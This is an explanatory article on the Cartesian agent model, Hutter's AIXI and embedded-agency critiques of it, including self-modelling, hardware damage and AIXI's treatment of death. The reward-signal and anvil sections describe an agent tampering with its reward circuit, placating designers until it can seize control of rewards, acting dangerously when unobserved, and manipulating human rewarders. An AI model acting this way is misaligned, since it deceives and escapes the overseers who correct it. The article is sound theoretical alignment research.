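# The Cartesian agent model and why agents embedded in their world break it

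## What a Cartesian agent is, and AIXI as the standard example (from 2000)

In the theory of artificial intelligence, a Cartesian agent is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through two channels, one for incoming sensory information and one for outgoing actions. The name refers to René Descartes, who held that mind and matter are different substances. Much of the mathematics of rational action assumes an agent of this sort, usually implicitly. By contrast, people, robots and running computer programs are embedded agents. They are physical parts of the world they act in, and events in that world can damage, alter or copy the processes that do their thinking.

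Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defined the term "Cartesian agent" in two pages on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. The pages are *Cartesian agent* (last edited 20 January 2016) and *Cartesian agent-environment boundary* (last edited the day before). According to Yudkowsky, the usual formal version consists of two Turing machines, one for the agent and one for the environment. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, a fixed set of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape. The environment machine takes in the agent's action and computes what the agent senses next, and the agent machine uses that to compute the next action. Nothing else crosses the Cartesian boundary between them. Yudkowsky writes that no event in such a universe can kill the agent or modify its processing. The universe can only send the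 agent sensory information, in a format that the agent reads.

A human being, which Yudkowsky calls a "naturalistic agent", is made of the same type of atoms as the world around it. The world can therefore change a person's thinking directly, as well as through the senses. Eating a certain kind of mushroom, unlike looking at a strange picture, directly alters the way a person thinks. Someone who drops an anvil on their own head may see it and feel pain, but the anvil also smashes the brain doing the computing, so no further sensations arrive.

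Yudkowsky adds that in work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend), Cartesian agents usually optimise sensory rewards. Either part of the input is a reward signal, or the agent maximises a function that it computes directly from its sense data. The definition page is three paragraphs long and does not mention AIXI. It contrasts Cartesian agents with humans but does not argue that anyone should build a research programme on that contrast.

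On another Arbital page, Yudkowsky (2015) describes AIXI as a combination of Solomonoff induction, expected utility maximisation and the Cartesian formalism. AIXI's inventor, Marcus Hutter, accepts the label. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the original AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating the player.

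### Building AIXI

Hutter first published the AIXI model in April 2000, under the name AIξ, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), a later and fuller account, explains the motive most clearly. With unlimited computing power, chess would be trivial because a machine could search every line of play, but driving a car or surviving in nature would not be, because nobody has stated precisely what problem the machine has to solve. Hutter offered AIXI as both a mathematical definition of the AI problem and its solution.

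The agent and the environment interact in cycles. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action and the environment responds with a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a number called the reward. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. Hutter draws the agent and the environment as two Turing machines that share two tapes. The agent writes actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Each machine also has a work tape for its private calculations, and the work tapes are "mutually inaccessible". Yudkowsky described the same picture thirteen years later.

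The two machines are symmetrical except for the reward, whose total the agent tries to maximize over its lifetime. Hutter wants this asymmetry because humans will eventually be the environment that the agent communicates with, and they want to dictate what counts as good.

If the agent knew which program the environment was running, it could simulate every policy against that program, add up the rewards and pick the policy with the highest total. Hutter calls this case unremarkable. But the agent does not know the program, so AIXI borrows from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 proposal for a general way to predict data from an unknown source.

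Solomonoff's universal prior is defined using a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, with fair coin flips as its input, written as zeros and ones. The prior gives each string of data the probability that the machine's output begins with that string. The flips spell out a particular program of *n* bits with probability 2^(−*n*), so every program that could have produced the data contributes, and each extra bit of length halves its contribution. Some programs stop printing after a while, so the probabilities of a string's possible continuations can add up to less than the probability of the string itself. Mathematicians call such an assignment of probabilities a semimeasure.

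This method provably predicts well when the source is computable. Suppose a 100-bit program generates the sequence. The prior gives the sequence a probability of at least 2^(−100), however long it grows. This probability is the product of the probabilities the predictor assigned to each true symbol, so it falls by at least half each time the predictor gives the true next symbol a probability of one half or less. That can happen at most 100 times. For random sources, Solomonoff proved that the predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones whenever the true distribution is computable.

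AIXI applies the same idea to programs that take actions as input. Its hypotheses are all computable environments, weighted by 2^(−program length). It learns by permanently discarding every program that, given the agent's actions, would have produced a different percept from the one that arrived. The remaining programs keep their relative weights. Noisy environments need no separate treatment because each is a mixture of deterministic ones. AIXI conditions on its whole history, rather than on a small set of recurring states as most reinforcement learning methods do, because Hutter had in mind percepts as rich as video images, which practically never repeat.

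What remains is the choice of action. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent on one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \,[\,r_k + \cdots + r_m\,] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The letter *q* stands for a program, ℓ(*q*) for its length in bits, and *U* for the universal machine that runs it. The condition under the last sum restricts it to programs that, given the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, print exactly the observations *o* and rewards *r* listed. The entries before cycle *k* are the ones that occurred, so programs that mispredicted them are excluded. The square bracket is the total reward from the present cycle *k* to the last cycle *m*. In front of it, sums and maxima alternate. Each sum averages over the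 percepts that might come, and each maximum picks the best action given what the agent will have seen by then. The "arg max" returns the best action itself, where "max" would return only its value. The weights do not add up to 1, but Hutter leaves out the normalization because dividing them by their total would not change which action is best.

### An ideal that no computer can run

Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but only a narrower claim has been proved. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, states that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. The report still treats AIXI as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. Hutter showed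 in 2003 that no universal agent can, in every environment, catch up in the long run with an agent that knew the environment from the start.

AIXI is uncomputable, which Hutter named as its major drawback in the first paper. Evaluating the last sum requires knowing which programs will print the required percepts. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no algorithm can always tell these apart from programs that are merely slow. This is Turing's halting problem, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives it as the reason Solomonoff induction is uncomputable too.

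Uncomputability comes in degrees. A quantity is limit computable if some program produces a series of guesses that ends up at the right answer, though an observer may never know when it has got there. Hutter wrote in 2012 that AIXI's actions are limit computable, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that this fails for AIXI with an infinite horizon as Hutter had originally defined it. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and detecting the tie is hard, even though either action would do. The other is that Hutter's definition of value conditions on the interaction going on forever. Accepting any action within a small margin ε of the best value avoids the first obstacle, and a different definition of value removes the second. With both changes, the agent is limit computable. (For the finite-lifetime agent in the formula above, their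 upper and lower bounds on the degree of uncomputability do not meet.) Hutter's own cut-down version, AIXI*tl*, considers only programs of at most *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps per cycle. It is computable, but needs time of the order of *t* · 2^*l*, and when *l* is 100 bits, the second factor is about 10^30.

Nobody can run AIXI, but the Arbital page *unbounded analysis*, the parent page of Yudkowsky's definition, uses chess to explain why such an agent is still worth studying. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how to play perfectly by searching the full tree of moves, which no computer could do. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 47 years later, after many further insights, but the page argues that anyone who cannot write down even the unrunnable program is confused about what the work consists of. On this view AIXI did for agents what Shannon did for chess, under conditions that the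 page lists: unlimited computing power for the agent but not for the environment, no self-modification, a reward signal among the percepts, and an impermeable barrier around the agent. Critics attacked the last condition. AIXI has also led to programs that do run. Hutter reports that one approximation learned Pacman, noughts and crosses and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. But Genewein and colleagues, who have good reason to favor the theory, grant that it has not been the main driver of modern AI.

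### A one-step example, and where the boundary sits

Suppose only two programs are still consistent with the history. Program A is 3 bits long and gives a reward of 0.5 for the action "left" and 0 for "right". Program B is 5 bits long and gives 0 for "left" and 1 for "right". Their weights are 2^(−3) = 1/8 and 2^(−5) = 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 after scaling them to sum to 1. The agent has one action to take, so it can use the one-step rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence*. For each action, it multiplies each possible reward by its probability and adds the results, then it takes the action with the larger sum.

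| | Program A (weight 0.8) | Program B (weight 0.2) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "left" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| "right" | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

The agent goes left. If it receives a reward of 0, program A is ruled out because it had predicted 0.5, and B now has all the weight. If there is another cycle, "right" is now worth 1 and "left" 0, so the agent goes right.

If B's reward for "left" is changed to 0.5, the same as A's, the agent no longer learns anything about which program is true by going left. With *m* cycles to go, always choosing "left" earns 0.5*m*. Trying "right" once and then keeping to the better action earns 0.6*m* − 0.4 on average, which is more when *m* exceeds 4. So AIXI explores when doing so increases its expected reward, with no special instruction to explore. But the threshold of 4 is 2 to the power of the difference in program length in bits. On a universal machine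 where B is 40 bits longer than A, the agent won't try "right" unless more than a trillion cycles remain.

AIXI's prior depends on a choice of universal machine, which the theory leaves open. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) makes this a serious objection. Incoming data will correct a pure predictor whichever machine is used, but an agent may never take the action that would correct it. The paper constructs universal priors under which AIXI behaves very badly, and shows that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when it is evaluated under a different prior. AIXI is therefore optimal only relative to its own prior, which is a weaker claim than Hutter made in 2000.

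A bad prior is a defect in AIXI's beliefs, so better beliefs would fix it, but they would not remove the Cartesian boundary. In the example, programs A and B affect the decision through the four reward numbers in the table and their two weights. Neither program contains the step that compares 0.4 with 0.2 and picks the larger. We could add a program C with a physics in which going right brings an anvil down on the computer. However long and detailed C is, it can specify the percepts that follow the anvil, but not that the comparison then works differently or no longer happens.

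The same holds for the full formula, where actions are inputs to *q* and percepts are all that *q* prints. Leike and Hutter state that an environment in this theory gives the probabilities of percepts for whatever actions are supplied, and is not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts. The row of maxima at the front of the formula supplies those actions in every cycle up to *m*. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) describes the agent's computation as taking place outside the environment's. A mushroom that changes how the agent thinks would have to change a "max" into something else, which no program in the mixture can do. C could predict an endless run of zero rewards after the anvil, but it cannot predict that the maximising stops. Later theorems addressed whether predicting those zero rewards amounts to AIXI expecting its own death.

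## The objection that real agents are part of the physical world (2003 to 2016)

Yudkowsky's definition of a Cartesian agent came late in a dispute that began on mailing lists soon after Hutter published AIXI. In April 2002 Hutter invited one list to discuss his model, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who worked in cryptography, replied the next day. Dai (2002), in *Re: decision theory papers*, objected that Hutter's agent pursues only reward, so anyone with a real objective must build it into the environment, which gives out the rewards. He argued that the part of the environment that judges the agent has to be as intelligent as the agent, or the agent will find ways to collect rewards without achieving anything, as drug users do. Dai later said that Hutter never answered him.

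Yudkowsky criticized AIXI in 2003 on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence. He was arguing with Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI system called Novamente and expected to learn how to make it moral by experimenting with it. Yudkowsky liked AIXI as a test case because Hutter had defined it completely, so nobody could answer an objection by promising another feature, as the designer of an unfinished system can. He claimed that humans could easily solve some physically possible problems that AIXI could not solve even in principle, and that the failure would show up in the rewards it earned. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, wrongly guessed that he meant Gödel-style questions about statements that refer to their own provability. Yudkowsky expected AIXI*tl*, the computable version, to do far better than people at those.

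His example was a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If an agent thinks its opponent will cooperate with probability *p* regardless of its own move, cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), which is always more, so it defects. But two copies of one program with the same inputs make the same move, so both defect and get 1 when they could have had 3. The example is weaker if the game goes on for many rounds, because "the opponent does whatever I do" is a short program that an agent like AIXI could learn from experience. But the agent still cannot work this out beforehand from the fact that the opponent is a copy.

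Yudkowsky kept much of the theory behind this to himself. He said that AIXI could not handle "Golden correlations", a term he had explained to only two people, and in 2011 his readers were still looking for a full written critique. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) provided one in a series of posts in 2013 and 2014, which included the dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*. Bensinger credited AIXI with bringing rigor to the subject. He imagined a machine powerful enough to run AIXI so that his argument would not depend on its uncomputability. Three anonymous AIXI specialists commented, and one wrote a long reply. Bensinger's best-known charge was that AIXI would drop an anvil on its own head, which led to a separate debate about death. His other charges concerned how AIXI represents itself, how it interprets changes to its hardware, and its preferences.

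### AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

An agent's hypothesis class is the set of environments to which it assigns nonzero probability. AIXI's class contains only computable environments, and AIXI itself is not computable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world with a working AIXI in it. Bensinger concluded that no amount of evidence could convince AIXI that it exists.

AIXI*tl* has the same trouble, as Nate Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, a MIRI report, showed in a few lines. A predictor with AIXI*tl*'s limits of *l* bits and *t* steps per turn has to run every program that fits them, so it takes more than *t* steps per turn itself. A world that contains the predictor must therefore take more than *t* steps per turn too, which puts that world outside the hypothesis class. The predictor gives its own existence a probability of zero. Raising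 *t* is no help because the predictor's own running time rises with it. (Bensinger added that AIXI*tl* is longer than *l* bits, but that does not follow. A program that tries out every program up to a certain length only has to state the length, which takes a few bits. The running time is what excludes it.)

Bensinger granted that AIXI*tl* could learn a lot about its parts. With only an outward-facing camera, it might study its shadow, find a reflective surface, ram a wall and examine the dent, or come across a filing cabinet full of AIXI specifications. The specialist thought no one could ask for more, because humans certainly lack complete self-understanding and it is probably impossible for any agent, perhaps for reasons related to Gödel's theorem, though the specialist had no proof. On this view, an agent needs to know how its observations and rewards depend on its actions, and AIXI learns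 that.

This reply is right that a useful self-model can leave things out. But people and AIXI fall short in different ways. A person can believe that there is a brain in their skull, and know a good deal about it, without being able to simulate it. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that print every percept, so it has no way to hold the belief that the world contains something whose output it can't compute. It has to make do with programs that get the world slightly wrong. The cost of this depends on how much the missing computation affects what the agent sees. For a robot alone in a warehouse, it may be close to nothing. For two AIXIs playing against each other it could be large, because each one's environment then contains an uncomputable opponent, and Solomonoff's proof of convergence covers only computable sources. (Researchers later dealt with this case using reflective oracles, idealised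 devices that answer questions about programs which may themselves consult the device.)

Soares argued more generally that Solomonoff's method works by being larger than the world it predicts, since one of the programs it contains is the world. An embedded agent is smaller than its world and has to reason about things it could never finish computing. It would need a theory of logical uncertainty, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts before working them out. Soares wrote in 2015 that no satisfactory theory of this kind existed.

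### Changes to the hardware

According to Bensinger, AIXI could discover that a camera and a computer carry signals between it and the rest of the world, but it would regard the computer as equipment and not as itself. *The Problem with AIXI* argues that even a Cartesian agent with accurate, detailed models of its hardware would not understand what serious damage does to it. It would not expect its mind to stop when the battery runs out. It would also be unable to improve itself, because it would see no reason to think that a better processor would improve its thinking.

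The specialist conceded that the theory assumes AIXI's actions will always follow its chosen policy, but thought this mostly harmless. Suppose that after step 718, choosing action 1 has the effect that action 2 used to have. AIXI's hypothesis class already contains this environment, because it is computable. AIXI will think that it took action 1, notice that the right arm went out instead of the left, and adjust. Changes to the sensors work the same way. Neither AIXI nor any other agent can understand a change that follows no computable rule. AIXI's chip needs no upgrades because it already computes the uncomputable, and AIXI is free to improve the rest of the robot.

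The specialist is correct about limbs and sensors. Program A from the earlier example gives a reward of 0.5 for "left" and nothing for "right", and a variant of it swaps these rewards after step 718. The variant has to specify the swap and when it happens, and the number 718 alone takes about 10 bits, so AIXI gives the variant little weight and does not predict the swap. But the first time "left" gives no reward, AIXI discards A and keeps the variant, and no learner could do much better without advance warning.

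But AIXI can misjudge an action that changes how its later actions are chosen. Suppose that in one cycle the agent can go left for a reward of 0.5, as usual, or take a drink that gives a reward of 1 and makes the machine go right for the next ten cycles. Going left in all eleven cycles gives 5.5 in total, while drinking gives only 1, because going right gives nothing. Yet if AIXI believes A, it values the drink at 6, because its formula assumes the best available action in each of the ten later cycles. It won't learn from the experience either, because its record shows that it went right ten times and got nothing, as A predicted. AIXI's hypotheses have to account for its percepts but not its actions, so the record never counts against A, however often AIXI drinks.

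The hypothesis class does contain a program that describes this situation correctly, one in which the environment ignores the agent's choices for ten cycles after a drink. But that program is longer than A and makes the same predictions as A for every action on record, so it never becomes more probable than A. Wyeth and Hutter later analyzed a variant of AIXI that has to predict its own actions as well as its percepts.

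The specialist's reply also doesn't cover damage to memory. No program can delete an entry from the history that the formula uses, so AIXI plans as if it will remember everything. But a blow that scrambled the robot's stored records would leave it making choices based on a false past. The remark about upgrades doesn't apply to real machines either. AIXI's imaginary chip can't be improved, but any computable approximation would choose better with a faster processor. If the approximation plans by the same formula, it would calculate no gain from an upgrade, because it already assumes that it will make the best choice in every future cycle.

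### Wanting the reward signal

Bensinger's remaining objection returns to Dai's 2002 complaint. Suppose AIXI*tl* learns about the circuit inside it that registers rewards. At first, the circuit's state predicts its rewards exactly as well as the reward sensor does. As soon as AIXI*tl* tries anything that separates the two, the circuit becomes the better predictor, and tampering with it becomes the most reliable way to get rewards. Bensinger noted that this is not an error by AIXI's own standards, since it does maximize reward, but it is a problem for the people who wanted the agent to do something else.

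Soares gives the example of an agent that gets rewards when its camera shows smiling human faces. A sufficiently capable agent would put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. The designers could punish any tricks they caught, but a capable agent would then placate them while looking for a way to take permanent control of the rewards. Yudkowsky had similarly told Goertzel in 2003 that an entirely selfish AI that depends on its programmer will learn to cooperate, as the programmer hopes, until it becomes strong enough not to need to. Soares also cites a real case from 2002, in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell set an evolutionary search program to design an oscillating circuit. The program produced a radio that picked up and amplified oscillations from nearby computers.

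Hutter had also accepted that intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten the humans who reward them, but he did not count this against AIXI in particular, because he thought any intelligence superior to humans could do it. He expected AIXI to leave its own reward circuit alone because the long-term consequences of tampering would be bad, which is why most people avoid hard drugs. This argument holds only while tampering endangers the agent. An agent that could seize the signal and still protect itself would lose nothing. The specialist had more confidence in upbringing. Designers could teach AIXI as parents teach children, by giving it very low rewards whenever it experimented with tampering. AIXI never explores more than its expected reward justifies, so in some environments it might settle on a false view of the world and never test it, which would be an advantage here. Even so, the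 specialist admitted that keeping control over long periods might be very hard.

The more popular reply was to change what the agent wants. Dai had already proposed goals about the internal state of the environment, because otherwise nobody could explain why people care about things they will never see, such as what happens after they die. He expected this to be very difficult, since there was hardly any theory about the internal states of arbitrary programs. Alex Mennen later described a version of AIXI with preferences about patterns inside the environment program rather than its output. Bensinger thought this would make the problem easier to handle.

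But a goal of this kind still has to be matched to something in the agent's model of the world. Soares imagines an agent whose only goal is to make diamond, measured as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. Its model is a Turing machine that happens to predict well, and it may be unclear which parts of the machine's working represent carbon atoms. If the best model uses quantum mechanics, it may contain only rough matches for the designers' idea of an atom, with many exceptions. Soares calls this the problem of ontology identification, and it arises even if the Cartesian boundary is real. He sets the smiling-faces example in a world with a sharp separation between agent and environment, and Bensinger noted that not all Cartesian agents seize their rewards and not all agents that do so are Cartesian. The reward problem is therefore a serious objection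 to AIXI, but only loosely an objection to its dualism.

### Bridge hypotheses and naturalized induction

Bensinger traced the failures in self-representation and self-modification to a rule that AIXI can never revise. In every hypothesis, the agent senses a number at the next step exactly when the environment program prints that number. The programs differ in everything else, but they all connect the agent's experiences to the world in this way.

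Bensinger proposed to replace the fixed rule with bridge hypotheses, which are revisable beliefs about which physical events are the agent's own experiences. A robot might begin by believing that it sees blue whenever a particular voltage appears in its camera cable. If someone fits a second camera or cuts the cable, the robot can revise this belief like any other. Its picture of the world would then combine a physical model that includes its own circuits with a bridge from some of those circuits to what it perceives. The robot could use the model to predict what a blow would do to its circuits, and the bridge to predict what it would perceive afterwards, if anything. Bensinger wanted a prior that favors simple physical laws and simple bridges, so that the agent could learn both from evidence. He called the open problem of formalizing such reasoning "naturalized induction".

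One reader of *The Problem with AIXI* asked why, if the Cartesian barrier is a fatal mistake, it is so hard to prove that one is not a brain in a vat steering a robot by remote control. The question is a problem for an agent that rules out dualism from the start. It is less of a problem for an agent with revisable bridges, which could consider remote control as one possibility among others, whereas AIXI has to assume it whatever it observes.

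Bensinger had no formal version. Soares tried to work out what one would have to contain by returning to the problem that Solomonoff had solved. Stating that problem requires a set of possible environments, a weighting of them, and a way to score predictions, such as a standard penalty for misplaced confidence. Solomonoff's choices do not carry over easily to an agent inside its world. Most programs do not contain the agent, so the set should include only those that do, but nobody has a good definition of what it means for a program to contain an agent. The set should also include the real world, whose physics may surprise everyone. It is also unclear whether an agent should score higher if it builds itself a new sensor, or if it simplifies the world to make it easier to predict.

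Soares calls this the induction problem and pairs it with an interaction problem: how an agent can learn to achieve goals in the world that contains it. Legg and Hutter had defined an agent's intelligence as, roughly, the weighted average reward that AIXI maximizes. That definition makes sense only if the world divides cleanly into agent and environment. Soares illustrates the difficulty with the Heating Up game, in which an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, for a reward of 1, or crack the box open and take all ten, for a reward of 10. Cracking the box requires reversing a hash, which is extremely laborious even though computing one is easy. The box also contains a thermometer, and if the agent gives off too much heat, the box destroys the prizes and the agent gets nothing, whichever action it picks.

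Nobody can write this game as an environment for AIXI, because AIXI's environments receive only the agent's actions. Two agents might both send the right code to the box, one after an efficient calculation and the other after a wasteful one that overheats. They should get different rewards, but an environment that receives only the code must reward them equally. Real computers always use power, take time and warm the room, whatever they decide. This makes the game a better example than more exotic kinds of damage, because the problem arises just from the agent thinking, even when nothing goes wrong with it.

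The game also raises a question about choice. AIXI can try out an action by feeding it to a program and checking the output. But if a deterministic agent is part of a deterministic world, the world's laws already settle what the agent will do, and it is not obvious what it means to ask what would happen if the agent did something else. Soares left this question open too.

### The dispute over updateless decision theory

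In the comments on Bensinger's series, Dai suggested that Bensinger was spending a lot of time on a problem that Dai's own updateless decision theory had already solved. An agent that follows this theory asks which outputs its decision algorithm should give for every possible input, considering all the universes it cares about, rather than what to do now given what it has seen. Dai argued that an algorithm's output is a logical fact, and that logical facts have physical consequences. For example, anyone can predict from Fermat's Last Theorem that no computer searching for a counterexample will ever find one. In the same way, an agent can suppose that its algorithm gives a certain output and work out what would follow wherever the algorithm is running. It would then need no special bridge hypotheses about itself and its experiences.

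Yudkowsky answered that this might deal with one aspect of the bridging problem. But the version of the theory that he could write as an equation still selected among maps from sensory inputs to actions, so what counts as an input had to be given in advance. It also relied on a "math intuition module" that nobody had built. It left open which universes to consider, how an agent recognizes its own algorithm inside one of them, and how it should reason about a world too large to simulate. Dai agreed that the choice of universes was unsolved and thought that a good theory of logical uncertainty might solve most of the rest. He saw no problem with inputs, because a preprocessor could turn any sense data into a standard format. Yudkowsky asked what would happen when the agent added a new sensor. He preferred an agent that could decide to treat any event in its own memory as an observation.

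Bensinger said that a solution would be extremely good news, but that he and several others did not understand the theory well enough to tell whether it solved the problem or restated it. He asked for concrete cases in which an updateless agent does better than AIXI. Vanessa Kosoy, another participant, described her own formalism, which gives events in memory and input channels similar status and applies Solomonoff's prior to descriptions of the whole universe instead of to the agent's sense data.

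Much of the disagreement was about whether reducing one problem to another that somebody would have to solve anyway counts as a solution. Dai was content with that, but Yudkowsky wasn't. The theory does remove the separation between agent and world that AIXI depends on. An updateless agent can reason about its own algorithm as part of the world, and about copies of it, which an agent needed to do in Yudkowsky's 2003 prisoner's dilemma. But the reduction leads to logical uncertainty and to questions about what would happen if an algorithm gave a different output, and Soares still listed both as unsolved a year later.

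## Can AIXI foresee its own death? (2014 to 2025)

Bensinger's anvil argument starts with an AIXI that has solved scientific problems better than any human, so its builders let it design its own experiments. It drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. According to Bensinger, it does this because all its hypotheses predict further percepts, so it can't consider the possibility that its percepts will end. It can only predict what they will be, based on its past experience. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger suggests that an AIXI that has noticed grit on its camera lens might expect a clearer view after smashing the camera.

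Bensinger's opponent in the dialogue is Xia, an invented defender of AIXI who proposes a series of repairs. Xia first suggests that a human supervisor lower AIXI's reward a little whenever it goes near a cliff. Bensinger answers that this would teach AIXI what the supervisor considers dangerous rather than what is dangerous. AIXI would also notice that punishments follow a hand moving towards a button, and would have reason to try the cliff when nobody was watching. Small punishments near the edge also wouldn't rule out a large reward at the bottom. Xia also suggests starting AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it will fear returning there when its body is destroyed. Bensinger expects AIXI either to recognize the deception or to carry the false belief into all its other reasoning.

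The anonymous specialist thought no repair was necessary. On this view, receiving no more observations is effectively the same as receiving "black" forever with a fixed reward, and AIXI already considers every computable version of the latter. It might still drop the anvil before learning that anvils are dangerous, but so might any learner. A reader called Cyan agreed, saying that small children would kill or maim themselves in the same way if their parents did not watch them. Another reader imagined AIXI running on several machines in different cities. Each time it lost a machine, it would find that it could no longer see or act in that city, and it could work out what losing the last one would mean.

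Bensinger accepted that any agent needs data, but asked whether any amount of it would teach AIXI that it can die. People learn this without having died, by watching others die and counting themselves as the same sort of thing. Bensinger argued that AIXI cannot do this because it does not model itself as one mind among many.

### What an ending costs in bits

Xia's best repair is to add programs that halt, but Bensinger replied that AIXI would give them too little weight. Suppose a program accounts for everything AIXI has seen so far and predicts more of the same after the anvil lands. A version that halts when the anvil lands needs extra instructions. No anvil has hit AIXI before, so both versions fit the record equally well and AIXI has no evidence favoring the longer one. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the version without them is about a million times more probable. Bensinger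 granted that after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 it is reasonable to expect 2 and then zeros forever. But a robot's memories don't count down like this, and every run of zeros it has experienced has ended.

Cyan disagreed, arguing that the shortest program that explains years of camera images probably simulates a physical world with the robot in it. To predict that percepts will continue after the robot is smashed, the program has to make an exception for one piece of that world, which takes extra bits. Another reader objected that every program has to single out that piece anyway, because it must specify which part of the world supplies the percepts.

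Both points are right, and the outcome depends on how the program reads off the percepts. One program might print the voltage in the camera cable at every clock tick. After the anvil lands, it keeps printing something, probably zeros. Another might wait for the next pulse in the cable and print that. After the anvil lands, it waits forever and prints nothing more, although it contains no instruction about endings. This second program isn't obviously longer than the first.

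Cole Wyeth made the general point about a decade later, in a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*. Standard AIXI considers histories that end, even if none of its programs can halt, because some programs loop forever without printing anything more. Bensinger had mentioned such programs in 2014, but only to explain why Solomonoff's weights add up to less than 1. The remaining dispute is about how much weight AIXI gives to histories that end.

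Comparing program lengths cannot settle that, because they depend on the choice of universal machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* showed that experience may not correct an agent that starts from a bad choice. The anvil is an extreme case, because AIXI has to decide before it has any data on anvils and will get no data afterwards if it decides wrongly.

### Death as missing probability

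Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, built a theory of death on these silent programs. AIXI's beliefs form a semimeasure, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, Martin and colleagues read the missing 0.1 as the agent's chance of dying at that step:

$$L_\nu(h,a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h,a)$$

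Here *ν* is an environment, *h* the history so far, *a* the action just taken and *e* a possible next percept. The agent is a policy that maps a history ending in a percept to the next action, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again.

A more familiar way to model death is as a state that the agent can enter but not leave, where it receives the same percept forever whatever it does. Martin and colleagues prove that the two models are equivalent if the reward in this state is 0. In any environment with missing probability, that probability can be made the chance of entering the death state without changing the value of any policy. This works because a policy's value is the sum of all the rewards it might receive, each multiplied by its probability (and by a discount for later steps). The death state adds only zeros to this sum, so the total is the same as if the interaction had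 ended.

The specialist was therefore right that AIXI will treat the end of its percepts like an endless blank. The specialist had suggested that the blank's fixed reward might be the worst possible or a neutral one. For a true ending, however, the reward is always 0, a value nobody chose.

The proof relies on a particular definition of value. Hutter's one-line formula counts only programs that output every percept up to the last cycle. If there are ten cycles, a program that gives a reward of 1 in each of the first four and then outputs nothing more adds nothing to the total, whereas Martin and colleagues would count its reward of 4.

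It also matters whether the missing probability is filled in. The usual method is Solomonoff normalization, which Wyeth and Hutter define as dividing the probability of each possible next percept by the sum for all of them. Suppose that with one step to go, "left" is certain to give a reward of 0.5, while "right" gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise kills the agent. Without normalization, "left" is worth 0.5 and "right" is worth 0.1, so the agent goes left. Normalization raises the probability of the reward for "right" from 0.1 to 1, so the agent goes right. Bensinger's description of an agent that cannot conceive of its own death fits this normalized AIXI well, but Hutter's formula does not normalize.

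### How the reward scale changes the choice

Death is always worth 0, so whether an agent prefers it depends on the other rewards. Martin and colleagues first consider an agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has a value above 0, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0. This is odd because in ordinary reinforcement learning, where probabilities add up to 1, adding the same constant to every reward does not change which policy is best.

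They suggest that designers might use this as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would want to destroy itself as soon as it was able to, instead of improving itself until it became a threat. Designers would not have to specify in advance what it must not do. They admit that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous, and that giving it a fairly safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem.

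These two theorems cover only death that is certain. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give an example where death is a matter of chance, the "perilous" environment. The agent has two actions, 1 and 2, and its reward is the number of the action it picks. Action 1 is safe, but action 2 has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. Always picking 1 is therefore worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. An agent that always picks 2 receives the reward at step *t* only if it survives *t* coin flips, so this policy is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ...) = 2/3. The agent picks action 1 because its value is higher.

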